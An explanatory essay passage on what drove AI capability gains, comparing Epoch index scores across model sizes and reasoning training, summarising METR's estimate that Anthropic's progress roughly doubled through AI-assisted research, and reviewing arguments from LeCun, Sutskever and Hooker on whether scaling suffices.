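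Models also differ in their strengths. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's scale for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", roughly a general intelligence with gaps. Its advantage over Opus 5.5 appears on long, difficult tasks, and thezvi thinks most household users would hardly notice it. We would expect an advantage on long tasks if a small gain in reliability per step compounds over hundreds of steps.

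### How much of the gain came from size?

PaLM, Falcon-180B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 all used roughly ten times GPT-3's training compute, so compute can't explain much of the difference among them. We can compare them using Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, fixed so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale doesn't mark human level.

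Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 don't include PaLM, but Falcon-180B scored 112, DeepSeek-V3 133 and the first version of Kimi K2 141. Kimi K2 came out 22 months after Falcon and scored 29 points higher. By comparison, GPT-5 is only 24 points above the original GPT-4. Most of the 29 points must come from better training text, network designs and post-training, although Falcon was probably weak for its compute, and the comparison doesn't include post-training compute.

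The same scores also allow a better test of the effect of size, because Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes by much the same method.

| Comparison | Increase in parameters | Gain on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, from 7 to 65 billion | 9 times | 13.8 |
| Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion | 10 times | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1, from 8 to 70 billion | 9 times | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1, from 70 to 405 billion | 6 times | 3.5 |

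So size helps when little else changes. The gain may be shrinking at larger sizes, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for the smallest Llama 2 model alone runs from 89 to 105.

Models also improved without getting larger. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 113.6 in July 2023, and Llama 3.3 with the same number scored 127.4 in December 2024. That gain of about 14 points is roughly what a tenfold increase in parameters had brought. Meta had trained Llama 3.3 on over seven times as much text and improved the post-training.

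From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose by 36 points. Even if each tenfold increase in size added 15 points, achieving that gain through size alone would have required a network about 250 times as large as GPT-4, or more than 400 trillion parameters on the unconfirmed estimate of GPT-4's size. Training on more text as well would have reduced the size needed, but probably not to one anyone has built. Larger networks can therefore explain only part of the progress since GPT-4.

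Small models have overtaken much larger ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. It scores 145 on the index, while Llama 3.1 405B scores 129 and GPT-4.5 scores 138. This comparison makes size look less important than it is. Developers often train small models partly on the output of large ones, so a small model's score can depend partly on a large model having been trained first. A small model may also do better on the benchmarks in the index than on rarer knowledge that it has no room to store.

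DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is an unusually clear example of the gains from post-training. The Chinese company built it from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, mainly by adding reinforcement learning, so the two have the same number of parameters. V3 scores 133.1, and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. A May 2025 update to R1, built on the same base, scores 142.0. Reasoning training therefore added 7 to 9 points in five months. Part of the gain came from getting the model to write much more before answering, which makes each answer more expensive.

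Across the whole industry, the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among models that don't reason at length, the best scores rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The difference between these rates doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the faster rate also includes the benefits of larger training runs and better text.

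The timing is uncertain too. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The rate went from about 8 points a year to about 15, though the scores for models before 2023 were very uncertain. The date of a change found by fitting two straight lines to scattered points could easily be off by a few months.

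Epoch AI also examined four measures of progress separately. On three of them, the best description was a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as fast, though several other accelerating curves fit each measure about as well. The fourth, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI notes that models began to write out their reasoning, do more reinforcement learning and use more compute per answer within the same few months. The trend therefore doesn't show how much each change contributed.

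Patel and Han's small experiments found large gains from newer text and training recipes, which is consistent with the Llama scores. We can't assign each cause an exact percentage of the improvement, because the causes multiply one another. For example, reinforcement learning works far better on a base model that sometimes gets the answer right, and such models first came from increasing scale.

### Anthropic's acceleration

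METR examined the question from inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data about benchmarks, training compute and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and took no payment.

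METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In findings quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. METR attributes most of the current speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mainly to assist people, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

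If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, it contributes as much to progress as before and something else must explain the extra speed, so METR's finding does not mean that compute has stopped mattering. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI contributes 80% of the additional 0.9, or 0.72, which is a little under 40% of the current pace. The remaining 60% or so comes from everything that drove progress before, including larger training runs, and from other new causes.

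Size may also matter indirectly, because Anthropic's researchers are getting help from models that years of scaling helped to produce. Running those models also takes a lot of computing power, whereas METR's statement is only about compute for training.

The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, as Bot Mutiny reports, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, a return to the normal rate would look like acceleration.

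Staff opinion is even weaker evidence. In informal polls, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers little weight. Even if one person writes code 12 times as fast, the company may still have to wait for the same training runs to finish.

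Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. But he said that explaining what drives the speedup "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster," as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

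### Is scaling enough?

The dispute is about whether larger networks and more data can supply what current models lack. Few people in it think that networks have stopped getting better with size.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to start his own company, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. He points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at roughly 2 megabytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. That is as much data as all the text a large model trains on. He thinks text leaves out most of what a child learns about the physical world, and that a machine needs an internal model of that world to plan.

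The byte count is less persuasive than it seems, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical and most of those bytes carry little new information. People blind from birth also learn to reason perfectly well. Fable 5.2's robot results are awkward for LeCun too. Anthropic says the model improved even on physical tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for, and its score on RoboDojo was more than double Fable 5.1's 27.6%. But controlling a simulated robot is very different from working in a real kitchen. Models like Fable also learn from images, and LeCun could reasonably answer that this supports the need for something besides text.

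LeCun has also argued that mistakes accumulate as a model writes one token after another. If each token has an independent chance of going wrong, a long enough answer is almost certain to fail. The argument works for a model that never notices its errors, but not for one that can test its code and fix it. If errors did accumulate this way, eight days of successful work on an operating system would be hard to explain.

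In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, arguing that they generalize far worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours of practice, while a model that excels at programming contests may, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first. Sutskever added afterwards that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

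This objection holds up better against the 2026 results than LeCun's does. High scores after training on tens of trillions of tokens don't show that a model learns efficiently, since a person needs only perhaps 200 million. But if a company can afford to train a model thoroughly on a profession once and then run a million copies, slow learning may be tolerable, except in work where every job is new. The Epoch work tasks that models failed could be an example of such work, or the models may just need more training on tasks like them.

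Sara Hooker, who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between compute and ability has become unreliable. She says that small models regularly beat larger ones, and that the best returns now come from areas such as better data and more computation at the time of answering. Epoch's scores include a good example. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scores 116, against 112 for Falcon-180B, even though it used about a fifth of the training compute. The two intervals overlap, but even equal scores would support her argument.

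The Llama table shows the limit of Hooker's argument. Falcon and Llama 3 differ in almost every way, but within each generation of Llama, the largest model outperformed the smallest. A developer who finds a better method can usually improve results further by applying it to a larger network.

Raschka's reading of OpenAI's falling losses supports the case for continuing to scale. thezvi quotes Alex Albert of Anthropic predicting that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". The bitter lesson is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for a pattern in which general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. METR saw no sign that Anthropic would run short of compute, data or ideas within a year, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

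Growing revenue also makes further scaling affordable, because it pays for more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. We can't tell from these figures how much ability each additional dollar will buy.

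Some of the disagreement arises because people use the word "scaling" differently. To Hooker and Sutskever it mostly means larger networks and more pretraining. To many people inside the companies it also covers reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and thousands of agents working together, all of which use more compute without adding parameters. Someone can believe that scaling in this broader sense still drives progress and that a network ten times larger, trained as GPT-3 was, would be a poor use of the money.
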